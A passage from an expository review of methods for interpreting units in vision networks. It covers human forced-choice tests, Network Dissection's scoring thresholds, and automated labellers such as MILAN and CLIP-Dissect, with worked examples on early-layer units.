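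Although researchers can test every unit, the team studied only the ten curve units, about 2% of mixed3b, and chose them because they already looked like curve units. The results support the label for those ten but show very little about whether a typical unit in the layer would pass the same tests.

The results also still depend on which images people choose to test. AlexNet's second-layer units have receptive fields 51 pixels wide, so 33,984 bars are a far smaller fraction of the possible images than they would be for Olshausen's tiny patch. Feature visualisation, which Hubel and Wiesel lacked, partly solves this problem by searching for strongly activating images without a person first choosing a shape. The team used it to generate several dissimilar images for each curve unit, and it produced curves every time. This makes it unlikely that the units respond as strongly to a second feature,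 but a search for the strongest responses can easily miss a feature that activates them more weakly.

### Outside the tested range

In *Tuning Landscapes of the Ventral Stream*, Wang and Ponce (2022) treat every classic tuning curve as a slice through a landscape with many more dimensions. The landscape's height is a unit's activation, which depends on thousands of pixel values. When an investigator rotates a drawn curve of fixed radius, colour and thickness, the image follows a single path through the space of pixel values, and the tuning curve shows the unit's activation along that path.

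Wang and Ponce found images that strongly activated neurons in the visual system, then varied each image in several ways. The neurons' responses fell smoothly in all directions from the peak, forming a bell shape. If a classifier's early units behaved like this, measuring their responses along a few lines through the peak would be enough to describe them well. The streaks in the curve units' heat maps suggest that their responses change less smoothly, at least on a fine scale.

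For the range of images it covers, a tuning curve is more informative than a word. "Curve" describes all ten units in the family, but their tuning curves peak at different angles and show how quickly each response fades. An investigator can also turn the result into a label, such as "curve facing up and to the left, radius around 60 pixels". Someone could use that label to predict the unit's response to new images better than they could with anything a crowd worker could reasonably write in half a minute.

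A unit can have a good tuning curve even if the investigator varied the wrong property. Unit 406 in mixed4a, just above the early layers, seems to respond to upward-facing curves, but it also responds at two other angles for no obvious reason. More drawings of single curves would only have confirmed this pattern. In photographs, the unit responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, which explains the pattern, and the team now describes it as detecting a tilted circle.

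## Testing whether people can predict a unit's response

In the forced-choice test, a participant looks at one set of images that activate a unit strongly and another set that activate it weakly, then picks which of two new images activates the unit more. Someone who guesses will be right half the time. The test doesn't depend on an investigator choosing which property to vary, as a tuning curve does, or on people having words for the feature, as a written label does.

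If a participant knows the answer in a share k of the trials and guesses in the rest, the expected score is k + (1 − k)/2. On this simple model, a score of 80% means knowing the answer in 60% of trials, and a score of 60% means knowing it in only 20%.

People may also beat chance without learning anything about the unit, for example by always picking the more striking image. Barez and colleagues therefore measure how useful an explanation is by the difference it makes:

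utility = P(correct with the explanation) − P(correct without it).

### Strongest and weakest photographs

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) report what they believe was the first such test on units inside a classifier. Ten people familiar with convolutional networks each judged 45 units of InceptionV1, five from each of the nine layers from mixed3a to mixed5b. For each unit, they saw nine reference images that activated it most and nine that activated it least. The two test images were always photographs, one from each extreme.

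When the reference images were photographs too, participants chose correctly 92% of the time, compared with 82% for feature visualisations and close to chance with no reference images. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. The researchers had included photographs only as a baseline and didn't expect them to work better, since feature visualisation is supposed to isolate what causes the activation.

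A second experiment with 23 people found no significant difference between experts and lay participants. The number of reference images mattered much more. With a single strongly activating image, participants scored 73% if it was a photograph and 64% if it was synthesised. With nine strongly and nine weakly activating images, they scored 91% for photographs and 72% for synthesised images. Some participants said the weakly activating images were crucial for ruling out the test image that resembled them.

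The first experiment tested ten units from the only two layers that count as early, mixed3a and mixed3b. Scores showed no clear trend with depth, although mixed3a and the last layer, mixed5b, seemed slightly harder than the rest. Each layer's score for one type of reference image is based on only 50 answers, so a small difference could easily be due to chance.

Synthesised images did not work better in lower layers, although Borowski and colleagues had expected them to. For one mixed3a unit, the photographs clearly separated horizontal stripes from vertical ones, while the direction of the lines in the synthesised images looked random. Eight of ten participants chose correctly with photographs and seven with synthesised images. Seven is not much evidence of understanding, since if all ten had guessed, there was about a 17% chance that at least seven would be right.

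The researchers suspect that the synthesised images were poor partly because the procedure forced the nine images to differ from one another. That requirement helped with the dog-fur unit in mixed4a, but for a unit that responds to stripes, it may vary the property a viewer needs to see.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

Two photographs from opposite extremes of a unit's activation usually differ in almost everything, so a participant can choose correctly without knowing which part of the image matters. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) removed most of these differences by showing two copies of the same strongly activating photograph, each with a square covering a different part. One square was placed where it reduced the unit's activation most, and the other where it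 reduced it least. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more.

The experiment had five conditions, with 50 crowd workers in each. Workers scored 60% with no reference images, 67% with feature visualisations, and 66–67% with photographs or a mixture of both. Photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch did no better, even though they indicated the right part of the image. By the measure Barez and colleagues propose, the reference images added about seven percentage points here, compared with roughly 40 for photographs in Borowski and colleagues' first experiment.

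Simple rules that ignore the unit did almost as well as the participants. Choosing the copy that left the main object visible was correct 63% of the time, as was choosing the copy whose square hid the plainer area. Carelessness probably doesn't explain the participants' low scores, because two of the researchers took the test and scored only one to six percentage points higher.

This version of the test is poorly suited to early units. The square was 90 pixels wide and covered about 16% of the area of a 224-by-224-pixel image. If an early unit responds to fine stripes and the photograph is full of them, a square hides about the same amount of pattern wherever it is placed. The two copies then produce similar activations, and workers tended to do worse when the activations were similar.

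One unit in mixed3b, the second of the nine layers tested, scored clearly below chance. Neither its reference images nor its test images made clear what it responds to. Each unit's scores varied little between conditions, so habits such as looking for the main object probably misled people more than the reference images did.

### Can annotators trust synthesised images?

In both experiments, people did no better with feature visualisations than with ordinary photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) show in *Don't trust your eyes* that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its feature visualisations show almost anything, while it processes photographs as before. Few networks are likely to have been altered, so it matters more whether feature visualisations are reliable for unaltered networks.

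Geirhos and colleagues synthesised images for the last-layer units of an unaltered InceptionV1, where each unit stands for a known category. They then compared the activations these images produced in every layer with those produced by photographs. In the first two thirds of the network, a synthesised "cat" and photographs of cats produced activations about as different as those produced by photographs of unrelated categories.

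This is weaker evidence about early units than it may seem, because the images were synthesised for last-layer units. Geirhos and colleagues accept that such an image may have different low-level features from a photograph. They did not run the check on images synthesised for early units, which have far fewer layers before them where the network could process the two kinds of image differently.

Their mathematical argument does apply to early layers, including the first. They ask whether someone who knows only the images that activate a unit most and least, and the activations these produce, can predict its response to a new image. For most kinds of function they considered, there is no guarantee that the person can. These functions include weighted sums of more than one input, which first-layer filters compute before the rectifier.

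A filter with two greyscale pixels, a and b, is enough to see why. Compare

f = (3a + b)/4 and g = (a + 3b)/4,

where black is 0 and white is 1. Both have their maximum, 1, when the two pixels are white and their minimum, 0, when they are black. Their extreme images are therefore identical. But if a is white and b is black, f gives 0.75 and g gives 0.25, so the extremes cannot even show whether the response is nearer the top or the bottom of the range.

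In the patch that activates a first-layer filter most, each colour channel is at its maximum wherever the filter's weight is positive and at its minimum wherever the weight is negative. The patch therefore shows the sign of every weight but not its size. Feature visualisation won't produce exactly this patch, because it also penalises unnatural images. Seeing a synthesised image doesn't guarantee that people will predict a unit's response correctly, but they can still usually be right, as the 82% score with such images shows.

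Synthesised images can also activate a unit far more strongly than normal. Borowski and colleagues found that their synthesised images nearly always produced activations about ten times as large as the most strongly activating photographs did. When they stopped the optimisation once the activation matched that of the photographs, the images hardly resembled any meaningful feature. So someone who labels a unit from a finished visualisation is describing a response that photographs don't produce.

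Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisations to form hypotheses about a unit rather than to confirm them, and always alongside other evidence such as dataset examples. The InceptionV1 catalogue largely meets this standard, since Olah's team also used dataset examples and weights. The crowd workers who labelled AlexNet units saw only photographs, so the criticism of feature visualisations does not affect their labels. It matters most for labels based on a single synthesised image.

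### Nine models compared

The experiments so far all used InceptionV1. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) extended the test with the strongest and weakest photographs to nine models. These included InceptionV1, which the paper calls GoogLeNet, several versions of ResNet-50, the newer convolutional network ConvNeXt, and two vision transformers.

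The researchers randomly drew 84 units from each model for the main comparison and tested 767 units in all. More than 1,900 crowd workers gave 133,310 answers, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks. Each unit in the main comparison had answers from 30 people, three times as many as in the first experiment by Borowski and colleagues.

With photographs as reference images, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for every model. Most differences between models were not statistically significant, but people did slightly worse on ConvNeXt and the vision transformers than on GoogLeNet, the oldest model tested. Feature visualisations helped less than photographs for all seven models on which the researchers tried them.

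People predicted the responses of some units much better than others, even within the same model. The researchers checked whether people did better on units that are rarely active, or on units whose activation is concentrated in one part of the image, but neither property was a useful guide.

In most models, a layer's depth also predicted little about how well people did. The exceptions were a ResNet and a vision transformer, both trained with CLIP, a method in which a network learns to match images with their captions. In both, scores rose strongly with depth. The correlations were much smaller when the same designs were trained on ImageNet. The researchers suggest that training on very large datasets may make later layers easier to understand and early layers harder.

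These results help explain why crowd workers' labels for AlexNet did worse in the lower layers. If early units were hard to describe only because English lacks words for them, they should be no harder than later units in a test that uses no words. This was largely true in most of the nine models, which gives some support to the vocabulary explanation. But in the two CLIP models, early units were harder even without words, so vocabulary cannot be the whole explanation for every network.

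The comparison is loose, because AlexNet was not among the nine models and the forced-choice test did not include first layers. In a proper test, the same people would label units and predict the responses of those same units.

### Less extreme photographs

In the main comparison, Zimmermann and colleagues made the test as easy as they could. For each unit, they took the strongly activating reference and test images from about the 200 photographs, out of 1.3 million, that activated it most. These photographs tend to resemble one another, so a participant could often match them by eye.

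They then repeated the test on ResNet-50 and its CLIP version with less extreme test images. The reference images still came from the far ends of the range, but the strongly activating test image now came from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations. Accuracy fell sharply even at the 99th percentile, where an image still activates the unit more than 99% of photographs do, and it was close to chance with feature visualisations. It fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles.

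Units that people found easy in the original test were not necessarily easy in the harder ones. A unit's score on extreme images is therefore a poor guide to how well people understand its response to most photographs.

Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether the harder test was unfair. If a unit responded most strongly to one feature and less strongly to another, the reference images would show only the first, and participants could not be expected to recognise the second. The researchers examined the activations of 15 GoogLeNet units and found that each unit's distribution had a single peak with smooth tails, so they concluded that a unit probably behaves similarly at the 95th percentile and at the extreme.

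However, a single peak doesn't rule out a second feature. A unit could respond very strongly to cats and moderately to cars, and if the two sets of activations overlapped, the combined distribution could still fall away smoothly. The test would then be hard because the extreme photographs leave out part of what the unit does.

This could happen in early layers. For example, InceptionV1's line units also respond moderately to small curves, so a participant who had seen only long lines would have no particular reason to choose a photograph of small curves.

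Another, less troubling explanation for some of the drop in accuracy is that participants may know which feature a unit responds to but struggle to estimate how much of it an image contains. For example, someone may know that a unit responds to vertical stripes and still find it hard to judge which of two street scenes has more of them. The experiment cannot distinguish these participants from those who have the wrong feature in mind.

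### Passing without a name for the feature

Borowski and colleagues admit that they were often surprised when participants chose correctly, and that they could not tell why. Participants described many strategies, including matching colours, edges, repeated patterns and small objects. A person can use any of these strategies without identifying the one property that the unit responds to.

Consider the first section's hypothetical unit that seems to detect sunsets at sea but really responds to orange above blue. In the easy version, the strongly activating test image will probably be another sunset. A participant who believes that the unit detects sunsets will then choose correctly, and so will one who has no belief about the unit and picks the image that looks most like the others. In a harder version, where the test image might not be a sunset, both could fail.

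A computer program can also pass the test by matching images. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participant with DreamSim, an existing model that estimates how similar two images look to people. For a test image q, the program averages its similarity to the strongly activating reference images, E⁺, and subtracts its average similarity to the weakly activating ones, E⁻:

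Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻).

If q⁺ is the test image that activates the unit more and q⁻ is the other one, the program's probability of choosing correctly is

p = σ( α × (Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)) ).

Here σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, and the constant α sets how strongly a given difference affects p. The researchers picked α using 5% of the units that people had already judged. A unit's Machine Interpretability Score is the average of p over 20 such choices.

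Across the units from the 2023 experiment, this score had a correlation of 0.80 with the share of people who chose correctly. The researchers estimate that even a perfect predictor would reach only about 0.82, because 30 answers per unit leave some random error. They also used the program to predict the 42 easiest and 42 hardest untested units in each of two networks. A new group of 236 participants did much better on the units predicted to be easy.

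The program predicts almost as well as possible which units people will find easy, without ever producing a description of a unit. People may not solve the test in the same way, but overall visual resemblance is enough to account for nearly all the differences in how easy the units are. A high score is therefore weak evidence that anyone could say what a unit responds to.

A low score is more informative. If people cannot match a new photograph to a unit's strongest ones even when the choice is this easy, those photographs probably have little visible in common, and a short label based on them is unlikely to predict the unit's response well.

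### The missing first layers

In the 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues left out the very first convolutional layers because researchers can interpret them more directly by looking at their filters. For GoogLeNet, they sampled only from the nine Inception blocks, as Borowski and colleagues had done. This also excluded conv2d1 and conv2d2, even though people cannot read their filters as pictures. If the 84 GoogLeNet units were spread evenly over the nine blocks, only about 19 came from mixed3a and mixed3b.

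A person who can inspect a filter may not be able to predict its response. The weights determine the response exactly, but the person still has to work out from a picture of them what the filter will do with a new patch. This may be easy for a filter with a clean stripe and very hard for the noisy filters that Kihara and colleagues found in a ResNet-34.

The automated score has been applied much more widely. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel report scoring every unit in 835 models, more than 70 million units, except those whose activation never changes. Taken literally, that includes the first convolutional layers. They also report that a layer's location and width influence its score.

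However, averages over a whole model reveal almost nothing about its first layer. In GoogLeNet, for example, the first layer has 64 of the roughly 7,000 units, or less than 1%. Brendel Group's *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, a companion web page, shows that convolutional layers mostly score higher than normalisation layers, which rescale activations, and that more accurate models tend to have lower average scores.

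Researchers would still need to check a separate score for first layers against people's judgments. The correlation of 0.80 comes from units that people judged in the 2023 study, none of which were in the very first convolutional layers. DreamSim also compares whole images. Two photographs may contain many edges at the same angle but look quite different overall, so the program could give a low score to a unit with a simple and consistent response.

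Applying the test unchanged to first layers has a more basic problem. These studies define a unit's activation for an image as its average over all positions, and Borowski and colleagues took that average before the rectifier. For a first-layer filter, averaging before the rectifier removes most of what the filter measures.

Take the greyscale filter with columns −1, 0, 1 and slide it along an image whose rows all have the pixel values x₁, x₂, …, xₙ. At position j, each of its three rows contributes xⱼ₊₁ − xⱼ₋₁. Over all positions, these contributions add up to

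xₙ + xₙ₋₁ − x₂ − x₁.

All but the two outermost pixels on each side cancel out. A picture of vertical stripes would have the same average as a blank wall if their left and right margins matched. The average for any other first-layer filter likewise depends almost entirely on the image's overall colour, apart from effects at the margins. Participants would therefore learn to predict average colour, even for a filter that responds only to edges.

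The cancellation could also affect some units deeper in the early layers. The high-low frequency units in mixed3a have weights of opposite sign on their two sides, which would largely cancel in an average taken before the rectifier. Averaging after the rectifier avoids this, because light-to-dark edges no longer subtract from what dark-to-light edges add.

For first-layer units, it would be better to replace whole photographs with patches the size of the receptive field, magnified for viewing, and to use the activation at a single position. The test patches could cover the full range of activations, including near misses such as the same edge with its light and dark sides swapped. One group of participants could see strongly activating patches as reference images, and another could see only a picture of the filter's weights. The second group's score would measure how well people can predict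 a unit's response by inspecting its filter.

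## Labelling units automatically

The Machine Interpretability Score rates units without human participants, but it doesn't produce labels. The best-known program that does is Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017. The crowd workers judged its labels alongside phrases written by people.

### Matching units to a list of concepts

Network Dissection needs a collection of images in which the regions already have labels. Zhou and colleagues built one, called Broden, by merging five existing datasets. It covers 1,197 concepts. For most types of concept, the labels mark individual pixels. The program then treats each unit as if it were trying to find one of these concepts:

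1. It runs every image through the network and records the unit's activation at every position.
2. It finds the level that only 0.5% of these activations exceed.
3. It enlarges each activation map to the size of the labelled image and marks the pixels that reach this level. The marked pixels are the unit's mask.
4. It compares the mask with the region labelled with each concept, and calculates a score called intersection over union (IoU).
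5. It labels the unit with the concept that scores highest, and counts the unit as a detector for that concept if the score is above 0.04.

If M is the unit's mask and L is the region labelled with the concept, the score is

IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|,

where the program adds up the pixels over all relevant images before dividing. Suppose that a unit's mask has 200 pixels, the concept covers 1,000, and they share 100. Together they cover 200 + 1,000 − 100 = 1,100 pixels, so the score is 100/1,100, or 0.09. The program accepts the label, although half of the mask lies outside the concept and the unit misses 90% of the concept's pixels. With masks of these sizes, an overlap of only 47 pixels would be enough to pass.

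A score of 0.04 is still well above chance. A unit active on a random 0.5% of pixels would score about 0.005 on average for a concept that covered 9% of pixels. The labels also reflect what a network has learned. Zhou and colleagues examined an AlexNet that was trained to add colour to grey images and so had never received colour as input. They found almost no colour units in its fifth layer.

### A threshold that works against colours

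The fixed thresholds are stricter for common concepts than for rare ones. A unit's mask covers about 0.5% of all pixels by construction. If a concept covers a larger share c of the pixels, the highest possible score is 0.005/c, which a unit reaches only if its whole mask lies inside the concept. The table shows the effect of this limit.

| Share of pixels the concept covers | Highest possible score | Share of the mask that must lie inside the concept to reach 0.04 |
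|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 8% |
| 2% | 0.25 | 19% |
| 5% | 0.10 | 42% |
| 9.1% | 0.055 | 74% |
| 12.5% | 0.04 | 100% |

Network Dissection counts a unit as a detector for a concept if the unit's mask, the 0.5% of pixels where it is most active, overlaps the concept's pixels with an intersection over union above 0.04. Its dataset, Broden, gives every pixel one of eleven colour names, so a colour covers 9.1% of pixels on average. A unit whose mask lies entirely within a colour of that frequency can score at most 0.055. If the colour covers more than an eighth of all pixels, even a unit that is active only on that colour falls below the threshold. For a rare concept, a unit can pass with over nine tenths of its mask outside the concept.

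The calculation is exact only for colours, which are one of the main things that early units respond to. For each type of concept, the program counts only images that have at least one label of that type. Every image has colour labels, but for other types of concept, a unit may be active on more or less than 0.5% of the pixels in the images counted.

Zhou and colleagues chose such a small share of activations because, when they raised it on AlexNet's fifth layer, more units matched general concepts such as colours and textures. With a larger share, a unit sensitive to paintings and another sensitive to horses both matched "brown". A small share brings out what is specific about such units, so it makes sense for a layer that contains object detectors. But a first-layer unit may respond to nothing more specific than a colour. At 4% of pixels, the largest share they show, the highest possible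 score for an average colour would be 0.44 instead of 0.055.

### A vocabulary without edges

Broden has only 11 colour concepts and 47 texture concepts. It has none for edges, lines or boundaries between two colours. Zhou and colleagues merged labels that differ only in position, such as "left" and "top". They acknowledge that a unit will score badly if it matches a concept that people understand but Broden lacks, such as the corner of a room.

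Even a correct texture label will usually score low in the first layer, because Broden's texture labels cover whole images. A unit that responds to vertical dark-to-light edges is active along only one side of each stripe, and only where the stripes are vertical. If its mask covers a tenth of the pixels in a tenth of the striped images and nothing else, the label "striped" is correct wherever the unit is active, but it scores only 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

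A results page that MIT CSAIL published for the method lists the best label for each of the 96 first-layer units of a network. Only 13 units pass, and between them they have seven labels: "red", "yellow", "purple", "blue", "veined", "frilly" and "sky". None of the 26 units labelled "striped", "banded" or "lined" passes, and neither do any of the 19 labelled "chequered". Of the 96 units, 73 score 0.02 or less.

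The units with stripe-like labels are probably mostly Gabor filters, which researchers can describe more exactly than anything else in the first layer. Their low scores are due more to the word list and the scoring rule than to the lack of a clear feature. The same may be true of some colours. The best "white" unit scores 0.03 and the best "black" unit 0.02, and both colours are probably common enough in photographs for the limit in the table to affect their scores.

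Some of the labels also describe things that a first-layer unit could not detect. Four units match "ball pit", perhaps because ball pits contain many boundaries between bright colours. The "sky" unit passes with a score of 0.06, but a filter that covers a small patch cannot distinguish the sky from a smooth blue wall. By contrast, on MIT CSAIL's page for the fifth layer of a network trained on scenes, 99 of 256 units pass, with 61 different labels. These include "car" and "mountain", which fifth-layer units could plausibly detect because their receptive fields are much larger.

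The researchers who sorted InceptionV1's units by hand noticed the same problem in mixed3b. Many units that seemed to them to detect curves, boundaries or eyes weakly matched something else, often an object that such an early layer seemed unlikely to detect. The best match for unit 372 was "cat", although the unit appears to respond to whiskers pointing left. The label makes some sense because cats have whiskers, but someone who relied on it would expect the unit to respond to a cat seen from behind, and would have no reason to expect a response to a spray of thin lines on a plain background.

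A wrong label of this kind is hard to spot from the score alone. A program can only choose from the words in its vocabulary, and the word for something that often appears with the feature may score higher than a more accurate but broader word. Adding "whiskers" to the vocabulary would help with unit 372, but not with a unit that responds to an arrangement of edges that has no name.

A larger list of words doesn't help either if they are the wrong kind of word. In *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks by Tagging Filters*, Nguyen, Weller and colleagues (2021) label units with ImageNet's 1,000 category names. For each category, their program averages every unit's activation over all images of that category, then attaches the category's name to the units with the highest averages in each layer.

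In VGG16's last convolutional layer, the tags can hint at what a unit responds to. One unit is tagged "goldfinch", "toucan" and "European fire salamander", so a reader might guess that it responds to black and yellow together, though the tags name only animals. The first layer has 64 units, so even if each of the 1,000 categories tags just one unit, a unit receives about 16 tags on average. The average rises to 250 if each category tags a quarter of the units, a setting Nguyen and colleagues also tried. They note that longer lists make it harder to see what the categories have in common.

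### How raters judged the labels

Raters accepted Network Dissection's labels for AlexNet least often in the first layer. The table shows the share of labels that raters accepted as a description of most of a unit's patches.

| Layer | All units | Colour units | Texture units | Object units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 37% | 44% | 26% | 0% |
| conv2 | 56% | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| conv3 | 54% | 55% | 42% | 57% |
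| conv4 | 59% | 42% | 54% | 65% |
| conv5 | 71% | 67% | 39% | 75% |

People's own phrases for the same units scored 82% in conv1 and 91% in conv5. The program scored lower in every layer, but the gap was 45 percentage points in the first layer and only 20 in the fifth. Bau and colleagues attribute the first-layer result to Broden's vocabulary, whose colours and textures match good descriptions for only a minority of units.

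The conv1 figures correspond to about 21 accepted labels out of 57, 16 for colour units and five for texture units. With so few units, the gap between colours and textures could easily be chance. The gap between people and the program is unlikely to be chance, because it is much larger and raters judged both the human and the program's labels for the same 57 units.

Raters probably also saw many labels that scored below the program's cutoff of 0.04. The percentages correspond to whole numbers of units only if all 57 units had a machine label, and most of those labels fell below the cutoff if this network resembles the one on MIT CSAIL's page. The 37% therefore probably reflects raters' judgments of the best available label for each unit, including low-scoring ones. If raters had voted only on labels that passed the cutoff, the figure might have been higher, but it would have covered far fewer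 units.

The program also labelled texture units poorly in the highest layer, conv5, where raters accepted only 39% of its labels, compared with 96% of the human phrases. Across all five layers, raters accepted about 48% of the program's labels for texture units, 51% for colour units and 65% for object units. They accepted 82% to 85% of the human phrases for each of these types. Part of the program's improvement with depth therefore comes from the growing number of object units, for which Broden has hundreds of words.

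Broden's vocabulary may explain why even colour units did poorly. Many first-layer colour units respond to a boundary between two colours, and Broden has words for individual colours but not for the boundaries between them. If a unit responds to red beside green, the label "red" is incomplete, and a rater who sees both colours in the patches could reasonably vote against it.

### Writing a caption

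MILAN, the program for which Hernandez and colleagues collected their three captions per unit, labels units without a fixed list of concepts. According to *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, it starts, as the workers did, from a unit's fifteen top images, with the regions marked where the activation is in the unit's top 1%. One model, trained on the workers' captions, estimates how likely a person is to describe those regions with a given phrase. Another, trained only on the text of the captions, estimates how likely a person is to use that phrase for any unit.

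MILAN then chooses the phrase d with the highest value of

log p(d | E) − λ log p(d),

where E is the set of marked regions and λ is 0.2. The second term gives an advantage to phrases that people rarely use for other units. Suppose that "lines" has a probability of 0.10 for these regions and 0.05 for units in general, while "thin horizontal lines" has 0.08 and 0.0005. The scores are −1.70 and −1.01, so the longer phrase wins even though it is slightly less likely for these regions. Without the second term, MILAN would choose "lines".

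This should help in early layers, where labels are often vague. But if λ were 1, the formula would also penalise ordinary words such as "the" and tend to produce ungrammatical sentences. So Hernandez and colleagues reduced λ and considered only the 50 phrases their search rated most likely for the regions.

MILAN can produce labels that Network Dissection could not, such as "the top boundaries of horizontal objects", which gives both a position and a direction. Hernandez and colleagues describe it as the first automatic method to identify features such as orientation, illumination and spatial relations at scale. They also show its failures. MILAN labelled brass instruments as noodle dishes, sometimes described the surroundings of the marked regions instead of the regions themselves, and gave some units vague labels such as "similar color patterns", which would fit a large share of first-layer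 units.

They trained MILAN on all networks except the one being tested, then compared each program's labels with the human captions, using the same BERTScore measure as before. For the AlexNet trained on ImageNet, MILAN averaged 0.38, compared with 0.34 for an ordinary captioning model without the second term and 0.24 for Network Dissection. For the corresponding ResNet-152, the scores were 0.35, 0.27 and 0.25, in the same order.

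MILAN's captions for AlexNet scored 0.38 against the workers' captions, which scored 0.25 against one another. If the two averages are comparable, MILAN's captions were closer to the workers' captions than those were to each other. This doesn't show that MILAN describes units better than a person does, because a program trained on thousands of captions learns typical wording, and a typical phrase tends to be fairly close to all three workers' captions even when they are far apart. In the same way, the average of three people's guesses at a weight is usually closer to each guess than the guesses are to one another.

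The scores depend on which networks supplied the training captions. A version of MILAN trained only on AlexNet units scored 0.28 on ResNet-152, and one trained only on ResNet-152 units scored 0.35 on AlexNet. Hernandez and colleagues call these experiments a sanity check and say they are not direct evidence that MILAN is useful or reliable.

Later captioning models improved on these scores only slightly. *DeViL* (2023) reports an average BERTScore of 0.382 for its own model, 0.381 for an adapted image captioner called ClipCap and 0.362 for MILAN, all trained on the same human captions. A difference of 0.02 means little, because the uninformative label "depictions" also did well on similar measures of text similarity. The averages also combine many layers, so they don't show whether the newer models describe early units any better.

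All of these models learn from crowd workers' captions, so their vocabulary comes from the workers. If hardly any worker mentions which side of an edge is dark, a captioning model is unlikely to learn to include it. Hernandez and colleagues found that MILAN's labels were sometimes more specific than the captions it was trained on. But labels for first-layer units would need to be specific mostly about angle, spacing and phase.

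### Labellers built on general-purpose models

Some programs use neither a fixed set of labelled image regions nor captions written for units. CLIP-Dissect, from 2022, uses a CLIP model to score how well each word in a long list fits each image in a large set. It then labels a unit with the word whose scores across the images rise and fall most closely with the unit's activations.

A researcher can add "vertical edge" to CLIP-Dissect's list of concepts without labelling any pixels. But CLIP scores each image as a whole, and nearly every photograph contains vertical edges, so the scores for that phrase would probably vary too little to be useful. Using small patches instead of whole photographs would make the scores more informative, although CLIP was trained mainly on ordinary captioned pictures and may be less reliable on a patch eleven pixels wide.

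Bai, Iyer and colleagues tested the empty label "depictions" in a paper that introduces their own program, Describe-and-Dissect. The program writes a caption for each image that strongly activates a unit, then uses a language model to reduce the captions to a few candidate labels. An image generator produces pictures for each candidate, and the program keeps the label whose pictures activate the unit most. This last step could catch the error with the whisker unit if "whiskers" were among the candidates, but it cannot correct a unit's label when every candidate names an object in the photographs.

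MAIA, from 2024, goes further by letting a vision-language model choose experiments. The model can look up the images that most activate a unit, generate new images or edit existing ones, measure the unit's response, and revise its label. Cammarata did something similar by hand for the curve units, but a program could do it for every unit in a layer. However, early units would require unusually exact images. A few lines of drawing code can turn an edge by ten degrees without changing its contrast, while an image generator may also change several other things.

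Most labelling programs give each unit one description, which is a poor fit for a polysemantic unit. PRISM, from 2025, groups the inputs that activate a unit and describes each group separately. It was developed for language models, where the inputs are pieces of text, but it could be adapted to image patches. For one of InceptionV1's line units, it might produce "long lines" and "small curves". This would work only if the sample included patches that activate the unit moderately, because curves would rarely appear among those that activate it most strongly.

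### Checking the labels

When the same program writes a label and scores it, a high score does not independently confirm the label. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) took units in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that Network Dissection classes as object detectors and measured how well each one detected its object. They found that the units often failed to respond to images of the object and often responded to images without it.

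In the worked example above, a unit passes despite both kinds of error. It hits only 100 of 1,000 pixels, and half of its active pixels are false alarms. Gale and colleagues measured whole images rather than pixels, so their figures would differ, but a threshold of 0.04 can allow many errors of both kinds. Their criticism is about objects, but Network Dissection used the same low threshold to accept labels for early units.

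A label can also be tested on new images. *CoSy* (2024) proposes generating pictures from a unit's label and comparing the unit's activations on them with its activations on unrelated images. This needs no human annotations, and it tests whether the label predicts what activates the unit. It is a less independent test for Describe-and-Dissect, which already uses generated pictures to choose its labels. A vague label can also pass. For example, a unit that responds to lines at thirty degrees will respond more to pictures of "lines" than to pictures of fog, because some of the lines will be at roughly the right angle.

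Oikarinen and colleagues, who measured crowd workers' mistakes, published a second paper in 2025 on the formulas people use to score labels. They proposed two sanity checks. One deletes many of a concept's correct annotations, and the other adds many false ones. A sound score should fall in both cases, but many common scores barely changed.

Suppose a unit is active on exactly the 100 pixels that show its concept. If someone wrongly marks 100 more pixels as the concept, all of the unit's active pixels still lie inside it, so a score based only on that share stays at 100% and can't penalise a label for being too broad. If someone instead deletes half of the correct pixels, the unit is still active on all that remain, so a score based only on hit rate, the share of the concept's pixels on which the unit is active, stays at 100% and can't penalise a label for being too narrow. Intersection over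 union falls from 1 to 0.5 in both cases. Network Dissection's formula therefore penalises both errors, and its trouble with early layers comes from the vocabulary and the thresholds.

For early units, the more important error is a label that is too broad. The label "edges" covers nearly everything a vertical-edge unit responds to, but also much that it doesn't. Any evaluation that uses only strongly activating images will miss this error, because all of those images contain edges. Oikarinen and colleagues' crowd study avoided the problem by sampling images more widely, but it covered only late layers.

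First-layer units allow a stricter check than any of these, since their weights determine their response to every possible patch. A researcher could turn a label into a rule, such as "active if the patch brightens from left to right within 20 degrees of level", and compare it with the unit's true activation on millions of patches with very little compute. This would not require raters, an image generator or a second model, and it would work equally well for labels from people and from programs.

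In Zhou and colleagues' vote, people beat a program by a wide margin on first-layer units. Hernandez and colleagues' results cannot show that MILAN does better, because their scores combine all of a network's layers and measure how closely a label matches what workers wrote. A program that labelled a unit "dark-to-light edge, thirty degrees from vertical" could score lower than one that wrote "lines", even if the first label predicted the unit's response far more accurately.

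## Features shared among units, and units with several features

Crowd workers, labelling programs and the forced-choice test all deal with one unit at a time, so none of them can reveal a feature spread across several units.

### Three features in two units

Suppose a layer has two units and represents three features. A vertical edge produces the activations (1, 0), meaning 1 in unit 1 and 0 in unit 2. A colour contrast produces (0, 1), and a brightness gradient produces (0.7, 0.7). Fainter versions produce proportionally smaller activations. For now, we assume that each patch contains at most one of the three features.

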